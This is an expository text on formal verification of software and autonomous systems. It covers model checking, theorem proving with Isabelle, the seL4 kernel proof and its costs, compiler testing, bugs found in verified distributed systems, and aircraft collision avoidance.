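A model checker works on a set of states, including at least one starting state, and a set of transitions, which define which states can follow each state. In the braking example, every state had exactly one successor. In software with several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side, a state can have several successors because the operating system can run any of the threads next.

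Suppose two threads in a robot both need the motor and the map, and each resource has a lock that only one thread can hold at a time. Thread 1 takes the motor lock and then the map lock, thread 2 takes them in the opposite order, and each releases both locks when it finishes. We can write a state as the number of locks each thread holds. From (0, 0), either thread can take its first lock, which leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the same thread then takes its second lock, it can finish, and the system returns to (0, 0). But if the other thread takes its first lock before that, the system reaches (1, 1), a deadlock, in which each thread waits forever for the lock the other holds.

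To find the deadlock, the model checker keeps a list of the states it has reached and computes the successors of each one until it finds no new states. Six of the nine combinations are reachable, and of these only (1, 1) has no successor. The checker returns the path (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) as a counterexample. A test would reach the deadlock only if the operating system switched threads in the short interval between the first lock and the second. If that interval lasts a few microseconds, the robot could work for weeks before it froze.

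Engineers usually write other requirements in temporal logic. TaxiNet's specification used □, which means "at every moment". The symbol ◇ means "now or at some later moment". Two requirements for the robot might be

□ ¬(motor₁ ∧ motor₂)

□ (wants₁ → ◇ has₁)

The upper formula expresses the safety property that the two threads never hold the motor lock at the same time. The lower one expresses the liveness property that whenever thread 1 requests both locks, it eventually has them.

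A finite path can break a safety property but not a liveness property, because the good event might still come after the path ends. For liveness, the checker therefore looks for a loop that the system could repeat forever without the good event. Suppose the programmer removes the deadlock by making both threads take the motor lock first. The checker then finds the loop (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 0), in which thread 2 repeatedly takes and releases both locks while thread 1 waits. This is a real fault only if the operating system can pass over a waiting thread forever. If it can't, the engineer can add that assumption to the environment model, E, and the counterexample disappears.

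### Ten to the tenth

Ten components with ten states each have 10¹⁰ combinations. A checker that handles a million states per second would need nearly three hours to go through them, and 80 gigabytes of memory if each state takes up eight bytes. With twenty such components, it would need about three million years. Not every combination is reachable, as the two threads show, but the number of reachable ones also tends to multiply as components are added.

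One remedy is to store a formula that describes a whole set of states instead of listing them. If four binary digits encode the state of each component, ten components need 40 digits. The set of all combinations with an even number of 1s has about 550 billion members. A binary decision diagram, which tests the digits one at a time, can represent this set with 79 decision points, because it needs to track only whether the count of 1s so far is even or odd. A symbolic model checker starts with the diagram for the starting states, adds every state reachable in one more step, and repeats this until the diagram stops changing. Some sets have no compact diagram, so memory remains a problem for them.

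Bounded model checking searches only for counterexamples of at most k steps. It turns the search into a single propositional formula for a SAT solver:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ))

I describes the starting states, T the transitions and B the bad states. Any solution is a counterexample. In the braking controller with the planted fault, the shortest crash takes three steps, so the formula has no solution for k = 2 but has one for k = 3. Fisher and colleagues point out that bounded search is not complete by itself and that many tools add a proof to make it complete. Completeness is easy to achieve for the braking car because no run lasts much longer than a hundred steps. Fisher and colleagues also name a third family of algorithms, IC3, which tries to build an invariant automatically from many small facts about the states.

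Model checkers can also start with a crude abstraction and refine it whenever it produces a false alarm. Suppose the model of the correct braking controller leaves out the car's speed. A car 6 metres from the wall might then be travelling at 40 m/s, and the checker reports a crash. The tool replays the crash on the full model, where the controller never lets the car get so close at that speed, so the counterexample is spurious. The tool then adds a fact to the abstraction that rules out this trace, and checks again. If that fact is v² ≤ 8d, the model needs only two states, one where the inequality holds and one where it doesn't, and no step leads from the first to the second. These two states replace the table of 2,211, and the inequality is the same invariant that a person had to supply for the proof.

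This kind of abstraction allows more behaviour than the real system has, so it can raise false alarms but can't hide a violation of a safety property. An abstraction that leaves out real behaviour can hide violations, but engineers often choose it because false alarms take so long to investigate.

### The work before the search

The search runs automatically, but people have to prepare its inputs. In *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015), Brat, Bushnell and colleagues applied model checking to the guidance and control software of a simulated twin-engine airliner. The work took their team of four verification experts, a software engineer and an aerospace engineer several person-months.

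The team turned 88 requirements into 20 properties of the guidance system. Three of these concerned parts, such as spoilers, that the model didn't contain. Another required the guidance system to be able to climb at a defined rate, "limited by minimum and maximum engine performance". This could mean that the system must always climb when commanded, at whatever rate the engines allow, or that it must climb only if the engines can deliver the requested rate. No algorithm can choose between these readings, so the team asked its domain expert. All but eight of the requirements depended on assumptions about the aircraft's physics, which experts confirmed but nobody verified formally. To keep the search feasible, the team split some properties by hand into assumptions and guarantees about individual components.

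Someone has to do this work for every new system, so many engineers call model checking semi-automated. Its value depends on what methods that take less effort would have found in the same time.

### Four teams and a Mars rover

NASA tried to measure this in the early 2000s. Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, report a controlled experiment on the software of K9, a test vehicle for planetary rovers. The program, called the Rover Executive, carried out plans made up of actions with conditions and time limits. It ran as a set of interacting threads. For a plan with two drives, one requirement was

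□ (end(drive1) → ◇[0,10] start(drive2))

which means that the second drive always starts within 10 seconds of the end of the first.

Four two-person teams each spent 16 hours on each of three successive versions of the program. The organisers had seeded the versions with faults that the original developers had made, taken from the program's change history. Ten of these faults counted in the end, including deadlocks, faults in the execution of plans, and one data race, in which two threads use a variable at the same time and at least one of them changes it.

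One team tested the software by writing plans and running them, sometimes with different operating systems or altered thread priorities. Another used runtime analysis, which examines a recording of each run for signs of errors. Its tool, JPaX, can detect a possible deadlock from a run in which none occurred. In the two-lock example, it only needs a run in which thread 1 takes the motor lock before the map lock and thread 2 takes them in the opposite order. The third team used Java PathFinder, a model checker that works directly on Java programs and explores the different orders in which threads can run. The fourth used static analysis, which examines the code without running it. That team had to work on a C version and looked for different kinds of errors, so the organisers left it out of the comparison.

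For four of the concurrency faults, Brat and colleagues describe which team found what:

| Seeded fault | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
| Subtler deadlock | Missed | Found | Found |
| Most complex deadlock | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Data race | Missed | Found in every version | Found only in the last version |

JPaX could not have found the most complex deadlock, because it detects only deadlocks in which threads take locks in a circular order. But it found the others within the first day of each version, needed no specification and gave no false alarms.

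The runtime analysis team also did best on the plan faults, although it found many of them as the testers did, by comparing printed output with what the plan required. It had a tool that could check runs against temporal-logic formulas, but for small plans, writing the formulas took longer than reading the output. The testers missed two faults that only malformed plans could trigger. They had set out to write such plans but did not try the combinations systematically. The model-checking team's generator was supposed to produce every plan up to a certain size, but a mistake in it left out some plans and hid one fault until the last version.

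Both members of the model-checking team said their main difficulty was understanding the program, which they needed to do above all to tell real errors from those caused by simplifications in the model. To limit the number of states, the organisers had supplied an abstraction in which any operation on time could return any result. The team found an error immediately, then spent hours establishing that the trace was spurious, although the program did contain the error in a different form. They replaced the abstraction with a clock that starts at zero and, each time the program reads it, either stays the same or advances, up to a fixed maximum. This clock leaves out some real timings, so it could have hidden faults, and a search that found no errors would not have proved the program correct. The team was using the model checker to find faults, and in the later versions kept it running almost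 all the time while doing other work. Preparation took longest in the first version, and false alarms became rarer with each version, which suggests that part of the effort is needed only once.

Testing came last on the seeded faults, but the teams also reported 18 faults that nobody had planted. Model checking found only two of these, and another team found both as well. Testing and runtime analysis found many more, though some of those may have been duplicates. The organisers couldn't tell, partly because a failed test doesn't come with a step-by-step trace of what went wrong, and they left all 18 out of the comparison. So the experiment gives good grounds for using model checking on deadlocks but little reason to think that it would have found the most faults overall.

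The static analysis team had a harder time. Runs generally took eight hours, and one took 23. The tool marked a huge number of operations as possible errors. The two users overlooked some obvious errors among these warnings and reported many that were not real. Sorting through the warnings made them read the code so carefully that they also found four logic mistakes in the program that the tool could not have detected.

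Each team had only two people, so nobody can separate the strengths of a method from those of its users. The organisers assigned people to the method they knew best, and one of the model-checking pair had helped to develop Java PathFinder. Some of the organisers had created Java PathFinder and JPaX. But the seeded faults were ones that developers had already caught, which probably helped the testers. Brat and colleagues don't claim that their results generalise, and the tools are now more than twenty years old. The experiment took about a person-year to run and analyse, which helps explain why few others have tried a similar one.

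Its organisers responded by building a framework in which the model checker generates all plans up to a given size, along with the temporal-logic formulas each plan should satisfy, and a runtime monitor checks the real program on every plan. The framework thus automatically generates the malformed plans that the testers had missed and the formulas that the runtime team had found too tedious to write.

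### A lane change to the wrong side

In the rover experiment, different people used different tools. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) describes a comparison in which the same researchers, Yuvaraj Selvaraj, Wolfgang Ahrendt and Martin Fabian, applied three tools to the Lateral State Manager, a piece of car-industry software that tracks the stages of an automated lane change. They required the car to change lanes only towards the side on which it is indicating.

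They translated the code by hand into two models. One was for Supremica, a control-engineering tool. The user marks the desirable states, and Supremica checks that the system can reach a marked state from every reachable state. The researchers modelled a lane change to the wrong side as a dead end, so Supremica would report any route to it as a violation. The other model was in TLA+, a language for describing systems that change step by step. Its model checker, TLC, visits every reachable state and checks whether a given condition holds there.

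Both tools returned a counterexample. The researchers then reviewed the code and ran simulations, which confirmed that the software really had the bug.

The third tool was SPARK, a programming language with built-in support for proof. The programmer gives each procedure a contract stating what must hold before it runs and what will hold afterwards, and the tool tries to prove that the code satisfies it. The researchers rewrote the component in SPARK, starting with one contract for the whole package, then kept adding contracts for individual procedures. SPARK couldn't prove some of the contracts and gave little indication of why. As with the stuck proof about the braking car, the researchers had to work out whether the code or the contract was at fault, and they found it hard to be sure.

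This doesn't make SPARK the weaker tool in general. The requirement describes what the component should do as a whole, while SPARK needs statements about individual procedures, and translating one into the other took most of the work. SPARK also checked the code for errors such as division by zero without any extra effort, and it worked on source code instead of a separate model. (The car's original code was in MATLAB, so even here a person had to rewrite it first.)

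Selvaraj describes the effort but doesn't report it in hours. Translating the code took considerable work but was manageable for one component, and he doubts that it would scale to larger software. The comparison covers only one component and one requirement. It also isn't a fair comparison, because what the researchers learned from one tool could help them with the next.

Hand translation also introduces errors. In a later study, Selvaraj and other colleagues tried to learn a model automatically by running the code and observing its responses. A standard algorithm, L*, failed to produce a model. Another, the Modular Plant Learner, succeeded after the researchers simplified the code's inputs, for example by merging variables. But the simplifications made it unclear how to express the lane-change requirement, and the researchers did not verify the learned model.

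### How a faulty controller can pass

A mistake in a model can do worse than cause a false alarm. Selvaraj and colleagues came across this danger when they used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. A typical theorem in KeYmaera X has the form

init → [(env; ctrl; plant)*] guarantee

In each round, the environment acts, the controller chooses, and the vehicle moves. The asterisk stands for any number of rounds. If the system starts in a state that satisfies init, then guarantee must hold at the end of every run. Assumptions about the environment are tests inside env. The logic discards any run that fails a test, so the theorem does not cover it.

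Suppose a car can drive at up to 40 m/s and its designer assumes that a new obstacle always appears at least 50 metres ahead. The model lets the environment choose any obstacle distance d that passes the test d ≥ 50, but by mistake it repeats this choice every second instead of only when a new obstacle appears. If the controller holds 40 m/s and never brakes, the car covers 40 metres in a second, which leaves at least 10, and then the environment moves the obstacle back to 50 metres or more. The theorem prover therefore correctly proves that the distance never drops below zero. On a real road, the car would hit a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead after 1.25 seconds.

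Selvaraj calls this an exploiting controller, because it relies on the environment to get out of its way. He also describes the unchallenged controller, which the assumptions never test. For example, if obstacles in the model always stay more than 200 metres away, the car never needs to brake. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other. If they require a distance of at least 50 metres and at most 40, no run satisfies them, so the theorem is true of every controller. The same can happen in a model checker, because a contradictory model has no runs to search.

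Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues proved two theorems that let an engineer rule out both of these errors by showing that the model meets certain conditions. A rougher check is to replace the controller with one that never brakes. If the proof still succeeds, something is wrong with the model.

The phrase "at the end of every run" can also mislead, because a car could pass through an obstacle mid-run and be at a safe distance when the run ends. One fix is to let the motion stop after any length of time, so that every moment is the end of some run. Another is to use an extension of the logic that has temporal operators.

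Even a sound proof may not establish the full requirement. For a controller that must avoid collisions with objects in front of the car, Selvaraj and colleagues proved that the car never exceeds a critical speed once it reaches a critical position. They assumed, but did not prove, that this prevents a collision.

### Handing over a table leg

If two methods use different models, a mistake in one may show up as a disagreement between their results. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) describes an attempt to find mistakes this way. BERT 2, a robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, helps a person assemble a table by handing over the legs. It should let go of a leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure are all correct.

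The team used three methods. PRISM, the probabilistic model checker from the TaxiNet study, analysed a model of the robot and the person. A simulator ran the robot's software through automatically generated tests, and people carried out handovers with the real robot. The team first compared PRISM and the simulator on the requirement for how often a handover must succeed, to learn about its assumptions before running physical experiments.

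Suppose, for example, that PRISM computes a success rate of 95%, but only 160 of 200 simulated handovers (80%) succeed. Chance would rarely shift the simulated rate by more than about three percentage points, so a gap of 15 means that the two models differ. Perhaps the simulated person looks away more often than the person in the PRISM model. Recording where people look during a few physical handovers could then settle which model needs to change. In the Bristol study, the researchers used results from one method to improve the models or requirements used with the others, so the comparison improves the models as much as it finds faults in the robot.

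Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can all share an assumption. The study considered a person who knows the robot and wants the handover to succeed. If the people in the model, the simulator and the laboratory all behave this way, three matching success rates are little evidence of how well handovers would work with a distracted newcomer. The study also can't be used to rank the methods, because each one changed what the next had to work with, so we don't know how many faults each would have found alone.

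### Current advice on choosing

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a research workshop, includes the Bristol robot among its eleven case studies. It lists extending this cross-checking beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem. Another case study, a robot arm that grasps space debris, supports the use of physical experiments because the limits of the real hardware caused problems for some requirements that appeared to be met in simulation.

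They generally advise choosing a method to suit the engineer's question. Model checking and theorem proving suit the design stage, when a model is available. Probabilistic model checking handles uncertainty, and theorem provers for hybrid systems handle the details of low-level control. If nobody can build an adequate model in advance, engineers can check the system while it runs. Testing is suited to the finished implementation.

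To make the choice more systematic, some participants rated the case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, such as how open the environment is, how severe and likely a failure would be, how complex the perception is, and how quickly a person would have to take over. They also rated how much each system needs properties such as safety, security, liveness and fairness. An engineer could then rate each verification method on how well it handles the same characteristics, and pick the one whose ratings best match the system's.

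Farrell and colleagues stress that the ratings are one group's subjective assessment. The scheme is also unfinished, because it needs profiles of the methods as well as of the systems, and they offer only examples. They suggest monitoring high-risk systems at run time to block dangerous manoeuvres, and using bounded model checking for complex perception. The monitor is easy to justify, but the suggestion about perception needs more support, because nobody could write down the set of images that TaxiNet's camera might take. Scores for take-over time ranged from 1 to 5, but every case scored 4 or 5 for risk, so the risk ratings don't help distinguish the systems or choose a method for them.

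The report leaves open how to combine results. Engineers can apply several methods to the same component, as in Bristol, or divide the system and verify each part with the method that suits it, linking the parts through assumptions and guarantees. ScenicProver uses the second approach and calculates an overall confidence, but only for evidence that fits its contracts. Farrell and colleagues ask whether a proof, a model-checking result and a set of tests provide different levels of confidence, whether their combined confidence can be expressed as a number, and whether the methods are checking the same property.

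The last question already arises for a single component. In the lane-change study, the researchers expressed one English sentence as a question about dead ends in Supremica, a condition on every state in TLA+ and a collection of contracts in SPARK. Supremica and TLC happened to agree. If only one of them had reported a violation, the researchers would have had to check whether their two formal versions meant the same thing before concluding anything about the car.

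## The seL4 operating-system kernel: what a full proof costs and what it leaves out

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. It decides which program runs next and which memory each program can use, so one fault in it can crash or expose everything else on the machine. seL4 is deliberately kept small, at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, by leaving jobs such as driving the network card to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe how they wrote the kernel and proved that its C code always behaves as a formal specification allows. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

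The researchers who checked the lane-change software had to translate its code by hand for the model checkers, but the seL4 team used a program to translate the kernel's C source into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL (HOL stands for higher-order logic).

### Goals, tactics and a proof kernel

An Isabelle user states a theorem, which becomes the goal, and then types commands called tactics. Each tactic either replaces a goal with simpler ones or proves it. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

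Operating systems keep waiting threads in lists, so a theorem about lists makes a suitable example: reversing a list twice gives back the original. Write [] for the empty list, x # q for the list q with x added at the front, and p @ q for p followed by q. Two lines define reversal:

rev [] = []

rev (x # q) = rev q @ [x]

The goal is rev (rev q) = q for every list q. The user types "induct q", and Isabelle replaces the goal with two new ones:

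1. rev (rev []) = []
2. if rev (rev q) = q, then rev (rev (x # q)) = x # q

The user then types "auto", which simplifies both goals using the definitions. The first disappears. In the second, Isabelle gets as far as

rev (rev q @ [x]) = x # q

and stops. This is true, but "auto" has no rule for reversing a list that has an extra item at the end. The user has to notice this and state the missing rule as a separate theorem:

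rev (p @ [x]) = x # rev p

Isabelle proves this with the same two commands, "induct p" and "auto". The original proof now works too. With p = rev q, the new rule turns the left side into x # rev (rev q), and the assumption turns that into x # q. A person had to supply the new rule, as with v² ≤ 2bd for the braking car, but the computer did all the calculation.

"auto" is a large program and may contain bugs, but Isabelle, like many proof assistants, relies on a small proof kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel) to check every step. Theorems are a data type that only the proof kernel can create, using one function for each basic rule of logic. For example, one function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Every tactic must build its result by calling these functions, so a bug in "auto" can at worst make a proof fail. Programmers can therefore make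 the automation as elaborate as they like, and the ideas can come from a person, a search program or an AI model (a later section covers AI-written proofs). Isabelle can also export a proof for a separate, simple program to check.

### Matching the code to the specification

seL4's abstract specification describes the effect of every request that a program can make to the kernel, but not how the kernel carries it out. The team proved that the C code refines this specification, which means that the specification allows everything the code can do.

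For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which picks the next thread to run, choose any thread that is ready or an idle thread that does nothing. Below this is an executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. This specification goes through the waiting threads in order of priority, removes blocked ones from the queue, and picks the first that is ready. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

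Suppose threads 1 and 2 are ready, and thread 3 has the highest priority but is blocked. The abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick thread 1, thread 2 or the idle thread. The executable specification checks thread 3 first, removes it from the queue because it is blocked, and picks thread 1, which the abstract specification allows. If a programmer deleted the check for blocked threads, the kernel would pick thread 3, and the proof would fail because the abstract specification doesn't allow that choice.

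To extend this argument to whole runs, the team defined a relation R between the states of the specification, σ, and those of the code, s. Write A(σ, σ′) if the specification allows a step from σ to σ′, and C(s, s′) if the code can take the system from s to s′. They had to prove that

R(σ, s) ∧ C(s, s′) → ∃σ′ (A(σ, σ′) ∧ R(σ′, s′))

In words, if the two states match and the code takes a step, the specification allows a step after which they match again. If they match at the start, then by induction every run of the code matches some run the specification allows. Klein and colleagues proved this correspondence twice, first between the abstract and executable specifications, then between the executable specification and the C code.

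Higher-order logic suits this argument because much of it concerns functions, sets and relations. In the team's model of C, for example, memory is a function from addresses to bytes. Refinement also implies a statement that quantifies over properties: for all properties P and Q, if the specification guarantees that Q holds after an operation whenever P held before it, then so does the C code. The team can therefore prove such facts about the much simpler specification and know that they hold for the code.

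The environment model, E, includes the programs that run on the kernel. The team modeled these programs as able to make any change to the memory they can access, so the theorem also covers buggy and malicious programs.

But refinement shows only that the code does what the specification allows. A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the abstract rule above. A specification that leaves choices open can also allow code that leaks secrets. If it allows either thread 1 or thread 2, the code could pick thread 1 when a secret bit is 0 and thread 2 when it is 1. Every step would be allowed, but anyone who could see which thread was running could work out the bit. Before the team could prove that seL4 protects secrets, they had to remove such choices from the specification and update the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months.

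### Twenty-three person-years

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give this breakdown of the original work:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel, including the Haskell prototype | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools, libraries and a formal model of C | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications in Isabelle | 0.5 |
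| Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proving that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The proof took about nine times as much work as the kernel, or about five times as much excluding work on reusable tools. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C and the proof at 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof per line of C. Excluding work on the tools, the team verified about 650 lines of C per person-year.

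Invariants accounted for about 80% of the work on the first refinement, and the team proved more than 150 of them. One is that if anyone holds permission to reply to a thread, that thread must be waiting for a reply. Others concern the structure of lists, for example that every backward link points to the right item. Such invariants took a lot of work because the team had to show that no code in the kernel breaks them, including code that has nothing to do with the list.

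Klein and colleagues estimate that a similar kernel would now take 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof, because the tools already exist. They compare this with 4 person-years for ordinary development without special assurance, a figure estimated with a formula based on lines of code, and conclude that verification roughly doubles the effort. But seL4 actually took 2.2 person-years to design and write, and 8 person-years is nearly four times that.

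seL4 compares more favourably with other high-assurance software. The kernel and its proof cost about $362 per line of code, while certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, costs $1,000 per line by a rule of thumb. The 2009 paper gives $10,000, which Klein and colleagues later called a typo. Even the highest level doesn't require a formal proof that links the code to the design.

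The proof effort also depends on the kernel having been designed for verification. The programmers gave up some ordinary features of C, such as calling functions through pointers, and kept interrupts off except at a few chosen points, so the team rarely had to reason about one activity interrupting another. The verified versions also run on a single processor core. Verifying an existing kernel written without these restrictions would probably take more effort per line, and Linux has millions of lines.

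### What the proof found

Before verification of the C code started in earnest, students had used the kernel in several projects and programmers had begun adapting it to another type of processor, which exposed 16 defects. The proof about the C code then uncovered another 144. The earlier proof about the two specifications had led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them to fix bugs in the design or algorithms.

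Many of the 144 bugs were simple mistakes, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one piece of code checked for zero. Many of the bugs could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Comparing 16 with 144 doesn't show how well a serious testing campaign would have done, because the students were using the kernel for their own projects and nobody reports spending anything like 11 person-years on tests. With that much effort, testers would surely have found some of the 144, but they would have had no way of knowing when they had found the last one.

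### What the team left unproved

The 2009 theorem assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct, and that the kernel managed the processor's caches correctly. It also left out the 1,200 lines of code that start the system. The team has since removed the assumption about the compiler. They translated the machine code into logic and used two automatic solvers to show, one function at a time, that it does what the C code does. This took about 2 person-years and found no compiler errors that affected seL4.

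The alternative was to use an already verified compiler. The team tried CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, and at first the verified kernel crashed. The fault was in the instructions for the linker, which assembles the compiled pieces into one program, and not in the kernel or the compiler. Those instructions relied on behaviour of the usual compiler, GCC, that the C standard doesn't guarantee. According to *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild*, checking the output also lets developers keep their existing compiler, whereas a verified one probably can't change fast enough to keep up with new optimisations and language features.

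The machine-code check succeeded for all the C functions in the original proof only when GCC used a lower level of optimisation, which slows the measured operations by 15% to 38%. At the usual level, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions.

The assumptions about hardware are harder to remove. The formal model assumes that an interrupt never arrives when the kernel has switched it off, but on one development board such interrupts arrived often. Klein and colleagues note that they could change the model to include this fault, but someone first had to observe it on a real board.

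The theorem guaranteed that every request to the kernel finishes, but not how soon. The team first calculated that the longest possible delays were around one second, far too long for a medical implant or an aircraft. Part of the delay came from the scheduler, which might have to remove a long line of blocked threads before it found one that was ready. The team redesigned it so that blocked threads never stay in the queue. This made "every thread in the queue is ready" a new invariant of the whole kernel, and verifying the new scheduler took 9 person-months. With this and other changes, the calculated limit for responding to an interrupt fell to 481 microseconds, and the longest delay the team measured was 95 microseconds. Some of the other changes were still unverified in 2014.

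The team has also extended the proofs to security. It took 7.4 person-months to prove that a program can't change data without permission, and more than 3 person-years to prove that information doesn't leak between programs when the system is configured correctly. The second proof revealed possible leaks that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. Most were not errors in the code, but anyone who needs strict separation must configure the system to block them.

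According to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, the proofs now also cover setting up user programs, many new kernel features, and more hardware, including Intel's 64-bit processors and the ARM extensions for running several operating systems on one machine. Amazon has used Isabelle on software with a similar purpose, which isolates customers from one another on its Nitro cloud servers.

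### When the code changes

Software changes constantly, and a proof about last year's code says nothing about this year's. The seL4 team re-runs all its proofs automatically after every change and then repairs the ones that fail. The cost depends on how many invariants the change affects:

| Change | Work to build it | Work to re-verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
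| New request that combines existing ones | A day | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Not reported (under 5% of the code) | About 1 person-year |

The last change was small, but the kernel now had to create and delete permissions in the middle of other operations, which broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on. However, Klein and colleagues point out that the verified code no longer needs bug fixes, which are a common kind of change.

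That applies only to the verified code. The original proof did not cover the path for passing short messages quickly. One experienced engineer later verified its 287 lines in about 5 person-months and found a small number of defects in rare cases. Fixing them required extra checks, which slowed the path from 224 processor cycles to 259, though later optimisation reduced this to 227.

### A verified compiler under random tests

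CompCert has been proved, roughly, to produce programs that do only what their C source allows. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. If the same valid source gives different results when compiled with two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong, so testers don't need to work out the right answer in advance.

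Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid input and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert's wrong-code errors came from parts the proof did not cover, such as the front end that reads the C source. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the team as saying that they spent about six years of processor time on the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 without finding any wrong-code errors. They had found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, where most optimisation takes place, but none in CompCert's.

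This is strong evidence for the proof, because the testers were trying to find errors in the compiler and their tool had found them in all the others. Ordinary compilers have since improved, and in a later test on a million random programs, CompCert, GCC and Clang, another popular compiler, all made no detectable errors. By the 3/N rule, this puts each compiler's error rate below about 3 in a million on such programs. CompCert's theorem also covers programs that Csmith would never generate.

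### Sixteen bugs around the proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, asked what still goes wrong in verified software. They studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent when messages arrive late or a server crashes. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are notoriously hard to implement correctly. More than eight months of reading code and testing turned up 16 bugs:

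| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Interface between the verified code and the operating system | 11 |
| Protocols | 0 |

Most of the interface bugs came from wrong assumptions about networks and disks. Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, but its proof assumed a reliable network, so a duplicated message could overwrite new data with old. Verdi erased its previous backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Nine of the 11 interface bugs could make a server crash or hang.

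One of these 11 is hard to classify. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function in Verdi ran out of memory and crashed another server that was helping it catch up. Verdi's developers had generated the function from verified code, and its logic was correct. But the proof assumed unlimited memory, much as seL4's original theorem left out time.

The tool bugs were more alarming, because they could have made the proofs worthless. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output too early and missed the message that the underlying solver had crashed, so it reported a pass even for a program containing a plainly false statement. The solver did crash in practice, because the download included libraries for the wrong type of processor. Neither bug was in the verifier's proof logic, so a small proof kernel would not have prevented them.

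IronFleet's specification also didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the implementation so that it no longer recognised repeated requests, and the changed code still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correctness didn't include exactly-once execution, and they added a comment to the code to make that clear. Anyone who had relied on the proof to rule out charging a customer twice, for example, would still have been mistaken.

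Chapar's developers defended their proof in a similar way, saying that the data stays consistent as long as the network behaves as the proof assumes. This is true, and the seL4 developers' white paper qualifies its claim in the same way, calling the kernel "bug free" with respect to its specification. But Chapar's own code used a network protocol that breaks the assumption, so the theorem didn't apply to the program that people would run.

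The defenders have a better argument in the bottom row of the table. Fonseca and colleagues looked for protocol bugs in the verified prototypes and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found protocol bugs in all four, 12 in total. They warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Proof seems to have worked well on the protocols, the hardest part of these systems, but protocol bugs made up only about 2% of the 555 reports in the sample. Most of the others concerned storage and management tools, which the verified prototypes mostly lacked or left unverified.

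Verified software therefore still needs tests, but the tests can focus on much less code. The faulty interfaces, specifications and tools typically came to a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that duplicates network messages, interrupts disk writes and feeds false statements to the verifier, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It also deletes parts of the implementation at random and checks whether the rest still passes verification, which can reveal requirements missing from the specification. Verifying more of the system helps too. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found no interface bugs in it.

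## Aircraft collision avoidance checked by all three methods

Large airliners carry a last-resort system for preventing mid-air collisions. It tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. The older system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), dates from the 1970s and has prevented many collisions, but two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002 when TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, and RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted it as the next standard on 20 September 2018.

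While the FAA was developing ACAS X, different teams examined it by simulation, probabilistic model checking and theorem proving. All the teams looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These distances define a flat, puck-shaped zone around each aircraft that no other aircraft may enter. No system can always keep this zone empty, because two aircraft that meet head-on at the same height may already be too close to turn away. An evaluation therefore has to establish how often ACAS X fails and whether better advice was available when it did.

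### A table of scores

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes how the designers of ACAS X computed when it should issue advisories such as "climb", instead of writing the rules by hand. They built a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with choices, in which the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and the advisory issued. A near-collision has a large negative score, and an advisory has a small negative score because alerts disturb pilots. An algorithm then works backwards from the end of the encounter to find the advisory with the best expected score in each state.

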